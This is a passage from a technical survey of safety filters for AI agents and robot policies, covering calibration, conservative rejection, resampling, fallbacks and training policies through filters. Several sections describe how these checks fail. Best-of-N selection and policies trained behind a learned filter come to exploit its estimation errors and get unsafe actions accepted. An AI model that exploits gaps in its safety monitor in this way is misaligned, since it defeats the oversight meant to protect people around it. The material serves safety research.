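The benefit on harder tests is less clear. On 150 tasks designed to involve harm, CORA executed harmful actions in 4.37% of steps, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, the unfiltered phone agent it builds on. But CORA also executed 79.8% of steps overall, compared with AutoGLM's 44.4%. Feng and colleagues call this share the "Goal Achievement Rate", but it counts executed steps, not achieved goals. On MobileRisk, a separate benchmark, CORA detected 76.5% of the risky cases but also flagged 53.9% of the safe ones.

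*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of calibration to whole episodes. The method keeps a running total of harm and calibrates when to stop the agent, so it accounts for harm that builds up over several tool calls. The bound is still on an average, this time over episodes.

### Why a filter has to reject safe actions

Kim and colleagues' robot arm held an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. Tilting the bottle would spill rice if it was full but was harmless if it was empty. One filter used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. Kim and colleagues calibrated both filters' limits on 50 recorded spills for a miss rate of 12%.

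| Filter | Spills with a full bottle | Harmless pours allowed with an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

The two filters were equally safe, but the one with only a camera stopped 82% of the harmless pours and 86% of the dangerous ones. It could not detect whether the bottle contained rice, so it could avoid spills only by stopping almost every pour. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

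Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) quantify this conservatism in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Their filters work with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The model first compresses the camera image and other readings into a short list of numbers, called a *latent*. If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent, the filter must either allow a given action in both or refuse it in both.

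Exact matches are rare in recorded data, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Here is an invented example with 100 safe actions and ten unsafe ones:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |

Cells 2 and 3 both contain unsafe actions, so the overlap is (50 + 10)/100 = 60%.

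The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can reject if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action in the data. To prove this, let cell j hold aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ unsafe ones. The filter must reject every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, so the number of safe actions it rejects is at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells. Dividing that sum by the total number of safe actions gives the overlap. A filter that rejects exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

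Letting a filter accept a few unsafe actions can greatly reduce the share of safe actions it rejects. In the example, a filter that may accept one of the ten unsafe actions can accept cell 2, and it then rejects 10% of the safe actions instead of 60%.

### Three ways to train the filter's inputs

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a maze. A randomly placed block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

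The first design trains the world model without safety labels and adds a classifier on top. The second includes the labels in the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate network on the labels to produce a latent for the filter. All three used δ = 0.02 and 598 unsafe calibration actions. Since 0.02 × (598 + 1) = 11.98, which is rounded down to 11, each limit was the 11th smallest score.

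| Design | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Safe actions rejected | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters missed about 2% of unsafe actions, as intended. But the first missed 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The world model had dropped the block from its latent, although the camera showed it. Mootz and colleagues tested this on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The first filter never judged both scenes in a pair correctly, while the filter with the separate network did so for 86% of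 pairs.

The planner reached 72% of goals without a filter, but 48% of episodes ended in a collision. With the separate network it still reached 72%, and collisions fell to about 7%. The other two filters reduced collisions further, to about 4% and 1%, largely because they stopped the ball so often.

The overlap is better for comparing designs than for predicting how many safe actions a filter will reject. The filters in the test used trained classifiers, which can separate actions within a cell, and were allowed some misses. That is why the first filter rejected 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The overlap also depends on cell size. For the separate network, it was above 50% with half as many groups of latents and 37% with twice as many.

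Missing information doesn't explain every rejection either. The same type of classifier still rejected 25.9% of safe actions when it had the exact positions of the ball and the block. Making the limit stricter by lowering δ from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions rejected from 30.2% to 66.8% for the first design and from 16.1% to 28.0% for the separate network.

These results come from one simulated maze. The 2% guarantee doesn't extend to the runs with the planner, because the calibration data came from random actions, while the planner chooses its actions to reach a goal.

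### When the filter changes the data

That gap between calibration and use is hard to close. A filter changes which actions the program executes, which changes the states it reaches and the actions the policy proposes there. The designer can recalibrate on the new data, but the new limit will change the data again. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) treats the general case, in which a decision threshold alters the distribution it was calibrated on. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its filter may break exchangeability in this way. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), on cruise control, notes that using a calibrated margin to change the filter requires a new calibration or another bound.

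Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how badly calibration can fail. The first version, from May 2026, included conformal safety theorems. The authors later audited the study, repeated every experiment and withdrew the theorems because the proofs assumed exchangeability between the calibration data and the trained policy.

Their filter protects a safety margin h, such as a drone's height above the lowest permitted altitude. A *Koopman model* predicts the next value of h by describing the motion with extra features that make it approximately linear. While h is not negative, the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that achieves

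predicted next h ≥ (1 − η)h + ρ.

Here η limits how quickly h may shrink, and ρ leaves room for prediction errors. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron set ρ to cover 95% of the errors on data from one policy. They then measured how many errors it covered on policies they had trained for the tasks. The table gives the median across policies, with the worst policy in brackets.

| Task | Little variation in the data | More variation in the data |
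|---|---|---|
| Drone in 2D, hovering | 72% (3%) | 96% (18%) |
| Drone in 2D, following a path | 54% (18%) | 88% (39%) |
| Drone in 3D, hovering | 80% (10%) | 96% (85%) |
| Drone in 3D, following a path | 31% (15%) | 93% (78%) |
| Walker | 23% (7%) | 64% (29%) |
| HalfCheetah | 18% (0%) | 53% (2%) |

The problem began with the data for the Koopman model, which came from a policy whose action in a given state varied only by a little random noise. If a drone always increases thrust when it is falling, the data can't separate the effect of the thrust from the effect of the fall. On the 3D drone, the model even had the wrong sign for the effect of one of the four motors. The calibration looked fine because the model still predicted well for actions close to those in the data, but its errors grew when the trained policies took different actions.

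Adding much more noise during data collection fixed most of this for the drones, as the right-hand column shows. Recalibrating ρ on a new policy's own episodes, without correcting the model, also restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large. In one case the margin exceeded the correction the motors could make in a single step, so the filter could no longer reliably meet its condition.

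Poor coverage matters more the closer the policy operates to the limit. The filtered drones were near the limit in at most 3% of steps, so most prediction errors did no harm. Walker and HalfCheetah, which have a speed limit, were near it in 69% and 99% of steps. For these two, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron also adjusted ρ during training, raising it after every prediction error it failed to cover and lowering it slightly otherwise. Without this adjustment, the share of steps over the speed limit rose from 2.4% to 31.9% on Walker and from zero to 72.3% on HalfCheetah.

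*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide when a backup policy should take over. Such rules control the long-run share of errors, not the errors in any one episode, so failures can still cluster at the worst moments. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead adds an allowance for how far each policy update can shift the data.

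### Testing the filtered policy as a whole

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's own solution is to test the policy and filter together. They freeze both and list several values of ρ in a fixed order, from largest to smallest. For each value in turn, they run 300 new episodes with the filter on, and the value passes if at most eight are unsafe. They stop at the first failure and use the last value that passed.

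If the true rate of unsafe episodes at some value exceeds 5%, that value has at most a 5% chance of passing. The procedure can return an unsafe value only if the first unsafe value on the list passes, so its chance of returning one is at most 5%. The procedure tests each value on episodes run with that value, which removes the circularity. The argument doesn't rely on the Koopman model being accurate.

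Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed, and none of those was unsafe in more than 4% of 200 further episodes. However, the walking and running robots became safe largely by moving slowly, and their returns fell. On Walker, the SAC policies went from 80% unsafe episodes to 0.1%, while their average return fell from 2,546 to 318. On HalfCheetah, unsafe episodes fell from 28% to 0.1% and average return from 2,710 to 1,878.

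An unsafe episode rate of 5% would be far too high if the harm were a serious injury. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 episodes without a failure. The result applies only to the policy as tested, so any further training requires a new test.

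## When the filter rejects what the policy was trained to do

A filter added after training changes only which of the policy's proposed actions the program executes, not the policy itself. Its effect depends on how often the policy proposes an acceptable action.

### The accepted share

The *support* of a policy in a given state is the set of actions to which it gives non-negligible probability there. The *accepted share*, written Z, is the total probability of the actions that pass the filter:

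Z = sum of π(a | s) over all accepted actions a

Suppose the program draws from the policy until an action passes. An accepted action a ends the search on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and the next one is a, which has probability (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹ × π(a | s). Adding this up over all k gives

new probability of a = π(a | s) / Z.

Every surviving probability grows by the same factor, 1/Z. The average number of draws is also 1/Z.

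The usual measure of the distance between the new policy and the old one is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the actions the new policy takes. Here the ratio is 1/Z for each of these actions, so the divergence is −ln Z.

In the four-action example, only C and D pass, so Z = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. As before, resampling selects C with probability 0.90 and D with probability 0.10, after ten draws on average. The divergence is about 2.30 nats. If the program stops after 16 draws, the chance that none has passed is 0.9¹⁶, or about 18.5%.

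Resampling diverges less from the original policy than any other policy that uses only accepted actions. Always taking C gives a divergence of −ln 0.09, or 2.41 nats, and always stopping gives 4.61 nats. But even small changes add up over an episode. If Z is 0.9 at every step, the unfiltered policy has only about a one in 38,000 chance of proposing 100 acceptable actions in a row, yet the filtered program executes such a sequence every time.

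When Z is zero, the formula divides by zero and resampling never ends. Most neural-network policies give every action some positive probability, so an exact zero is unusual, but a Z of one in a million is no better in practice. Tightening the injury limit in the example to 0.0004 leaves only D, so Z is 0.01 and 16 draws miss D 85% of the time. A program can check every action when there are only four, but a robot arm or a language-model agent has far too many for that, so it needs a fallback that doesn't come from the policy.

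### Acceptable actions that training neglected

Even when Z is above zero, the policy may have learned little about the actions that pass the filter. In the example, the policy takes D once in 100 visits, so training had few chances to get the ratio between C and D right. If training had given C and D probabilities of 0.07 and 0.03 instead of 0.09 and 0.01, the unfiltered reward would have fallen only slightly, from 8.96 to 8.88. But filtering divides these probabilities by Z, which enlarges the error. D's probability after filtering would be 0.30 instead of 0.10, and the reward would be 4.8 instead of 5.6.

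Training can also make an action rare in the states where it is needed. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a character who has to walk along a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so each update there makes it less likely. The network represents the corridor and the staircase with many of the same features, so these updates also make "descend" less likely at the staircase, before the character has ever reached it.

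They prove a bound for a simplified policy that starts with equal probabilities for n actions. Let K be the total of these indirect reductions in the action's score at the unvisited state. The action's probability there is then at most

e⁻ᴷ / n.

With four actions and K = 5, that is under 0.2%. Many training methods add a bonus for keeping choices random, which guarantees a minimum probability, but this minimum can be extremely small. With a maximum reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.01, it is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

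The theorem is about actions that are invalid in every state visited so far, but the same problem seems to apply to emergency stops. Stopping is worse than continuing in nearly every state visited during training, so the policy's probability of stopping may fall almost to zero before it reaches the rare state where stopping is the only acceptable action.

Masking unacceptable actions during training prevents this suppression. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that a mask both rescales the probabilities and stops training from adjusting the scores of the masked actions. A mask added only after training rescales the probabilities in the same way, but by then the suppression has already happened.

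### Unfamiliar states after an intervention

An action that the filter accepts can lead to a state that was absent from the policy's training data. This is a particular problem for *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They usually learn by imitating human demonstrations, which were recorded without a filter changing the arm's movements.

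*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. The filter uses a *control barrier function*, a measure of the safety margin, and changes each movement only as much as needed to keep that margin from shrinking too fast. Each figure below comes from 20 runs.

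| Model | Task | Collision-free, no filter | Collision-free, filter | Task completed, no filter | Task completed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Sponge | 0% | 100% | 30% | 5% |
| π0.5 | Drawer | 0% | 100% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Sponge | 0% | 100% | 35% | 40% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Drawer | 0% | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 completed each task only once in 20 runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to states that the demonstrations hardly covered. Retraining on the same number of more varied demonstrations raised completion to between 65% and 90% with the filter on, which supports that explanation.

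A filter can avoid some of these states by changing a movement's speed but not its path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) describes a filter that turns the policy's next few actions into a planned path and brakes along it when a person comes too close. The policy's inputs are camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so they look normal even when the arm is slow or stopped. In a task where the arm sorted blocks next to a moving human hand, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with this filter and 43% with a barrier function. In simulation, average success over three tasks was 70% with the braking switched off, 69% with it on and 4% with the barrier function.

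Braking works here because the hand eventually moves away. Braking can't get the arm past a stationary obstacle, a case Römer and colleagues leave to future work. In the tasks that Huang and colleagues used, an arm that only braked would have stopped in front of the obstacle and stayed there.

The same trouble can affect a hand-written controller. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a simulated robot that had to stack blocks in a given order. A filter steered it away from the wrong block. When the filter had exact block positions, the robot kept to the order in 94% of runs with four blocks but completed the stack in only 14%. Most failures occurred because the filter left the gripper where the controller, which followed a fixed plan, could not grasp the block. Others were caused by later collisions with the growing stack.

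### Why the safest-looking action is often an underestimate

Drawing another proposal after each rejection also raises the chance that an error in the risk estimate lets an unacceptable action through. Suppose a filter misses 2% of unacceptable actions and its errors are independent across draws. If every proposal is unacceptable, the chance that the filter accepts one is 2% after one draw, 28% after 16 and 73% after 64.

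If some proposals are acceptable, the share of executed actions that should have failed is

(1 − Z) × 0.02 / ((1 − Z) × 0.02 + Z)

where Z now stands for the share that is truly acceptable.

| Proposals that are truly acceptable | Average number of draws | Executed actions that should have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 34 | 66% |
| 0% | 50 | 100% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. A calibrated miss rate of 2% applies to one proposed action, so it is a poor guide to the safety of the action that a program ends up with after dozens of attempts. Zhang and colleagues warn of a related problem with CASEL, their system for agents that use tools. Its calibrated bound covers all accepted actions together, but a program that then selects some of them can concentrate the harmful ones.

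Choosing the action with the lowest estimate has the same weakness, and it is worse when some actions are less familiar than others. For example, one familiar action might have a true risk of 0.4, estimated correctly, while ten unfamiliar ones each have a true risk of 0.5, estimated with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each of the ten then has a 37% chance of looking safer than the familiar action, and there is a 99% chance that at least one does. The program will almost always pick a more dangerous action because its risk is estimated less accurately. The glucose controller that Liu and colleagues built can make this error whenever no insulin dose meets its limit, since it then takes the dose with the lowest predicted risk.

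In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues measured the effect in simulated robot tasks. The π0.5 model proposed N candidate movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted the outcome of each. In one test, these were random errors in the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. They then kept only the candidates with no predicted violation, which amounts to a hard filter, and chose the one that made the most progress on the task.

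The filter found no acceptable movement at 268 decisions when it had five candidates, and at none when it had 50 or 75. But the number of decisions at which it chose an unsafe movement that it had predicted to be safe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that increase may come from the 268 decisions, which are not included in the 95 and were probably among the more dangerous ones. That would still be a bad result, because the filter would have chosen an unsafe movement instead of reporting that it found no safe one.

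Overall, going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%, across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, with a selection rule that weighed safety against progress. With an accurate simulator the share fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the benefit. Khattar and colleagues also found groups of tasks in which violations rose as the number of candidates grew, but they picked those groups after seeing the results. Choosing at random among high-scoring candidates, a method related to soft reweighting, helped modestly. It cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2% for a simulated arm that responded too strongly to commands.

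### What safety critics see in training

Learned risk estimates are often worst for the actions that a filter most needs to judge. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, trace this to the training data. A common method trains a critic together with a *safety policy*, which aims only to avoid failure, and fills the training data with that policy's actions. Their robot had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A safety policy may never grasp the bag, so the training data contain few examples of lifting or dragging it. Once in use, the filter has to judge those actions because the task policy proposes them.

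The remedy is to take half of the training runs from the safety policy and half from the task policy. The runs happen inside a learned world model, so producing them causes no real spills. Nakamura and colleagues tested the change with a fixed, unsafe lifting motion. Without the task policy's data, the filter made erratic corrections and the robot spilled sweets in 20% of trials. The filter trained with this data made smoother corrections, sliding the bag along the table, and failed less often.

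A second change affects how the critic learns what counts as failure. Because people label images only as failed or not failed, the learned safety margin tends to jump at the boundary and stay flat elsewhere, so the filter cannot compare two actions until failure is close. Penalising steep changes in the margin during training makes it smoother using the same labels.

They then combined both changes and let the filter correct a learned task policy, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

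| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy when the action fails | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function without the smoother margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function with both changes | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but only the last let the robot do more of its work. The robot still stalled in 60% of trials from one starting position, partly because the filter's corrections sometimes led to states that the task policy hadn't been trained on. Mixing the data also ties the critic to one task policy, because a new policy may propose actions that are again missing from the critic's training data.

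Other results confirm that the errors are large enough to matter. In *SEVI* (2026), a standard safety critic tested under unfamiliar conditions had a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on one robot task and 0.58 on another, where guessing would give 0.5. A critic that also estimated its own uncertainty reached 0.80 and 0.74. On three simulated tasks in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), the critic had classified as safe between 12.5% and 25.7% of the executed actions that were followed by a violation. Some of these actions may have been acceptable when taken, since a later action could have caused the violation.

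### Detecting danger is easier than choosing a safe action

After rejecting an action, a filter has to identify a safe alternative in the same state. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this ability separately from the ability to detect danger. A vision-language-action model proposed 16 candidate movements, each lasting half a second, and the robot executed the first half of one before the model proposed new ones. An episode counted as unsafe if the robot pushed a non-task object more than 5 mm, used a contact force above 200 newtons, hit itself or tilted a carried object too far.

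The filter had the best possible predictor, an exact copy of the simulator in which the robot was working:

1. It simulated the model's first choice, and the robot executed it if no violation followed.
2. Otherwise it simulated the other 15 candidates and chose the one with the fewest violations.
3. If all 16 led to a violation, it also tried two short fallback motions, one that lifted the gripper by about 2 cm and one that also moved it away from the nearest object outside the task. It used a fallback if that led to fewer violations.

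With this filter, the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, two sets of simulated household tasks. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the harder of the two LIBERO sets tested, the safe share rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. The filter changed the model's first choice in fewer than 5% of decisions.

Bolla then trained six safety critics on 46,202 decisions, using the simulator's safe or unsafe label for each of the 16 candidates at every decision. AUROC measures a critic's accuracy as the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random unsafe case than to a random safe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

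| Critic | AUROC across all states | AUROC among candidates in one state |
|---|---|---|
| Five critics that see the candidate | 0.778–0.864 | 0.551–0.560 |
| One critic that sees only the state | 0.864 | 0.5 |

The critic without the candidate as input detected danger as well as any of the others. It necessarily gives all 16 candidates in a state the same score, so it can't help choose among them, and the critics that did receive the candidate were hardly better at choosing.

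An invented example shows how both numbers can be true. Near a glass, 14 of 16 movements are unsafe, and over an empty table only one of 16 is. A critic that scores every movement 0.8 near the glass and 0.1 over the table has an AUROC of 0.91 across the 32 movements, but its scores don't distinguish the two safe movements near the glass from the 14 unsafe ones. A filter that rejects any movement scoring above 0.5 would reject all 16 near the glass, including the two safe ones.

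When the first choice was unsafe and the candidates included both safe and unsafe ones, the best critic picked a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick. One likely reason is that a critic can learn to rank candidates only from decisions with both safe and unsafe ones, and only 1,641 of the training decisions, under 4%, had both. Neither a ranking loss nor giving these decisions more weight helped, although adding more of them improved ranking slightly. The critics also learned from only one policy's data, so the result doesn't rule out better critics. Three models that predict the future, including one that generates video, ranked candidates no better than chance or only a little better.

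Choosing a safe candidate also requires much more accurate information about the scene than detecting an unsafe one. On LIBERO-Spatial, the easier set, Bolla gave the simulator object positions with a median error of 2.35 mm. It still detected unsafe first choices with an AUROC of 0.95, but its rate of picking a safe candidate fell from 100% to 61%. In full runs, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10.

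The median position error was a poor predictor of how much of the safety gain was lost. A network that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm on objects outside the task, but one estimate in ten was off by 3.4 mm or more. With this network, the filter kept 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain than it did with normally distributed errors of a similar median. A position estimator, like the policies it is meant to protect, can be accurate in most cases and still have large errors in the tail.

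### When no candidate is safe

None of 64 candidates was safe at 43% of the decisions where π0.5's first choice was unsafe on LIBERO-Spatial, and at 44% of those on LIBERO-10. When all of the first 16 candidates were unsafe, increasing the number to 64 produced a safe one only a quarter of the time.

These failures reflect more than bad luck in sampling. At 171 decisions where 64 candidates had failed, Bolla drew 64 more and found a safe one only 6.4% of the time. If even 1% of the policy's proposals had been acceptable at each of these decisions, 64 more independent draws would have succeeded 47% of the time. So at most of them, the policy had almost no chance of proposing an acceptable action. Yet safe actions were often close by, since small systematic changes to the first choice produced a safe movement at 76.6% of the same decisions.

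Further tests used 106 decisions where all 16 candidates were unsafe. Sampling again resolved 6% of them, pausing 42%, holding the arm still 66%, and moving the arm before proposing new candidates 76%.

Bolla also ran the filter for π0.5 with only the fallbacks and with only the other candidates. The gains in the table are calculated from how far each version fell short of the full filter.

| Options after a rejection | Gain in safe episodes, LIBERO-Spatial | Gain in safe episodes, LIBERO-10 |
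|---|---|---|
| Other candidates, then fallbacks | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Fallbacks only | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |
| Other candidates only | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |

Two simple fallback motions achieved most of the gain without the policy's other candidates. Adding the candidates helped the robot complete more tasks, with success on LIBERO-10 falling by 5 points under the full filter and by 7 with fallbacks alone. The comparison covers one policy in simulation, where the exact simulator checked every fallback before the robot used it, and a robot outside simulation has no such check. Even in simulation, the method was too slow for real time, taking 5 to 8 seconds after an unsafe first choice to plan a quarter of a second of movement.

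### Staying within the support or leaving it

When a filter rejects an action and chooses another of the policy's own proposals, the policy can usually carry on afterwards, and the critic is more likely to have seen similar actions. Tabbara and colleagues compared taking the candidate that passed the filter and was closest to the original proposal with handing control to a safety policy. Taking the closest candidate gave equal or higher task success in six of eight settings, with similar safety in most of them. The braking filter's results also support staying close to what the policy proposed, since it kept the arm on familiar paths and lost almost no performance.

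But sampling again only works if the policy's support contains an acceptable action. If it doesn't, further sampling mostly gives the estimator more chances to make a mistake, and a program that samples until something passes will eventually execute an unacceptable action. A fallback fixed in advance gives the estimator only one chance to make a mistake. In the earlier calculation, a dangerous fallback has a 2% chance of passing, compared with 73% for at least one of 64 dangerous candidates.

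It therefore seems best to try a few of the policy's own alternatives, then switch to a fallback outside the policy's support. The number of attempts should depend on the filter's miss rate. With a miss rate of 2%, three draws keep the chance of accepting an unacceptable action below 6%, even if every proposal is unacceptable. With a miss rate of 10%, that chance could reach 27%, so the system should probably use the fallback after the first rejection.

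The fallback needs its own evidence of safety in the states where the program will use it, including the unfamiliar ones that earlier interventions produce. By the same rule as for test episodes, if a fallback has worked in 300 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be up to 1%. The trials also provide no evidence about kinds of state that they didn't include. A fallback such as lifting a gripper by 2 cm is easy to test and leaves the arm near where it was.

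A safe fallback can still leave the robot stuck. If the robot pauses and nothing around it changes, a fixed policy receives the same state again and proposes the same kind of action, which the filter rejects again. Tabbara and colleagues saw this when a robot had to wipe a table without touching certain objects. The arm jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it. With exact object positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 84% to 48%, but the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to under 9%.

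## Training the policy and the filter together

The robot that jittered in front of an obstacle kept proposing blocked movements because its policy could not learn from experience. The main remedy is to keep the filter on during training, so that the policy learns from the actions actually executed and learns which proposals the filter allows.

### The filter as part of the environment

When the policy proposes action a in state s, the program executes the action φ(s, a). During training, the proposal earns the reward and leads to the next state that φ(s, a) produces. The learning algorithm needs no changes, because it treats the filter as part of the environment.

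In the four-action example, take the usual limits of 0.001 for injury and 0.05 for damage, with stopping as the fallback. With the filter, proposing A, B or D earns 2, and proposing C earns 6. A policy trained with the filter in place always proposes C and earns 6, compared with 2.36 for the original policy with the filter added afterwards. But the chance of at least one injury in 1,000 decisions rises from 4% to 39%, because the original policy mostly ended up stopping and the new one never stops. Training through a filter teaches a policy to use everything the limits allow, so the designer has to check the total risk again.

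### The optimality theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with an ideal filter can reach as much reward as the best policy that never fails, even though the filter takes options away.

Let Ω be the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω. A *perfect filter* always executes a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every episode starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the world, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time. It then has three parts:

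1. No failure occurs during training, whatever the policy proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter on, given the same conditions, such as enough exploration.
3. If a policy is within ε of the best possible return in the filtered task, then policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The third part follows from comparing two maximisations. With V(s) for the best discounted reward obtainable from state s, the filtered task involves

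max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). The original task, restricted to safe actions, involves

max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

φ(s, a) is always a safe action, and every safe action is the output for some proposal a, because safe proposals pass unchanged. The two maxima are therefore equal for any V. In each task, the best values are the only V that equals its own maximum in every state (discounting ensures there is only one), so both tasks have the same best values. A policy's return in the filtered task is the return of the actions the program executes, which completes the proof.

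The filter has to be permissive as well as safe. If it rejects some safe actions, the same argument yields only the best policy among those the filter allows, which may be much worse. In the four-action example with an injury limit of 0.0004, even perfect training can do no better than stopping, which earns a reward of 2.

A perfect filter is also as strict as a classical shield. But the part of the argument about reward also holds for a filter that tolerates some risk, as long as the filter accepts the same actions in a given state throughout training. A risk estimate that assumes the current policy will act next doesn't meet this condition, because the estimate changes as the policy learns. A limit based on the episode's unspent budget doesn't meet it either, unless the policy can observe that budget.

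Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. One task was to drive to a goal among four fixed pillars, and the other was to circle as fast as possible inside a walled square. They compared two filters that shared the same learned fallback policy. The *value-based* filter uses a learned critic to judge safety. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the proposal only if the car can nearly stop.

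The rollout-based filter had no violations in five training runs per task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or SAC without a filter. Both filtered versions matched or exceeded the returns of those two methods. In the circling task, the rollout-based version learned faster than the others and reached a higher return, perhaps because it lost no time to crashes.

These results support the theorem, but the conditions were favorable. The rollout-based filter had access to the simulator itself, and nothing else moved, so stopping was always safe.

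### Training behind a learned filter

Training a policy through an imperfect filter maximises reward over all the actions the filter accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. Suppose the estimator wrongly puts A's injury risk below the limit in one state out of 100, and the original policy takes A in that state 60% of the time. A policy trained through the filter would learn to propose A there every time, and in a longer task it could learn to reach such states more often. Picking the best of many candidates exploits the filter's errors in a similar way, but training can do so over millions of steps.

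One precaution is to keep correcting the filter while the policy learns. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, do this with stored data that include earlier unsafe steps. A critic predicts the worst harm still to come after an action, assuming the safest possible behavior from then on. The filter is a second network, which turns the proposed action into the executed one. It learns to minimise

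(size of the change)² + w × (predicted harm above the limit)

where the weight w grows during training. The policy itself learns from the task reward alone. The table shows results for a simulated car circling inside a bounded area, with three training runs per row.

| Version | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and filter trained together | 19.2 | 100% |
| New policy trained through the finished filter | 18.5 | 100% |
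| Policy trained without the filter, which is then added | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| Search over 1,025 actions in place of the filter network | 18.8 | 96.9% |
| Filter trained with a quarter of the maximum w | 19.0 | 95.3% |

Training the policy without the filter reduced the return by more than half. The finished filter also worked for a new policy, though on the same task. This is encouraging because critics often fail on actions proposed by a policy they haven't seen.

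The last row points to a weakness. On a simpler problem, where the highest rewards lie outside the safe region, the same cut in w reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%. Nothing checks the network's output before the robot executes it, so FAITH is not a hard filter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the learned version has no formal guarantee.

FAITH works on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk as instructed while keeping every part of its body out of protected areas, such as the space around a person. FAITH raised the share of safe episodes from 80.4% without a filter to 99.95% and kept 97% of the original return. A simpler barrier filter added to the finished walking policy was equally safe but kept 90% of the return.

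The advantage was less clear when something pushed the robot at the start of each episode. FAITH was safe in 85.5% of episodes and the simpler filter in 84.5%, but FAITH's return was about 30% lower because the robot sometimes gave up its balance to fall away from the protected area.

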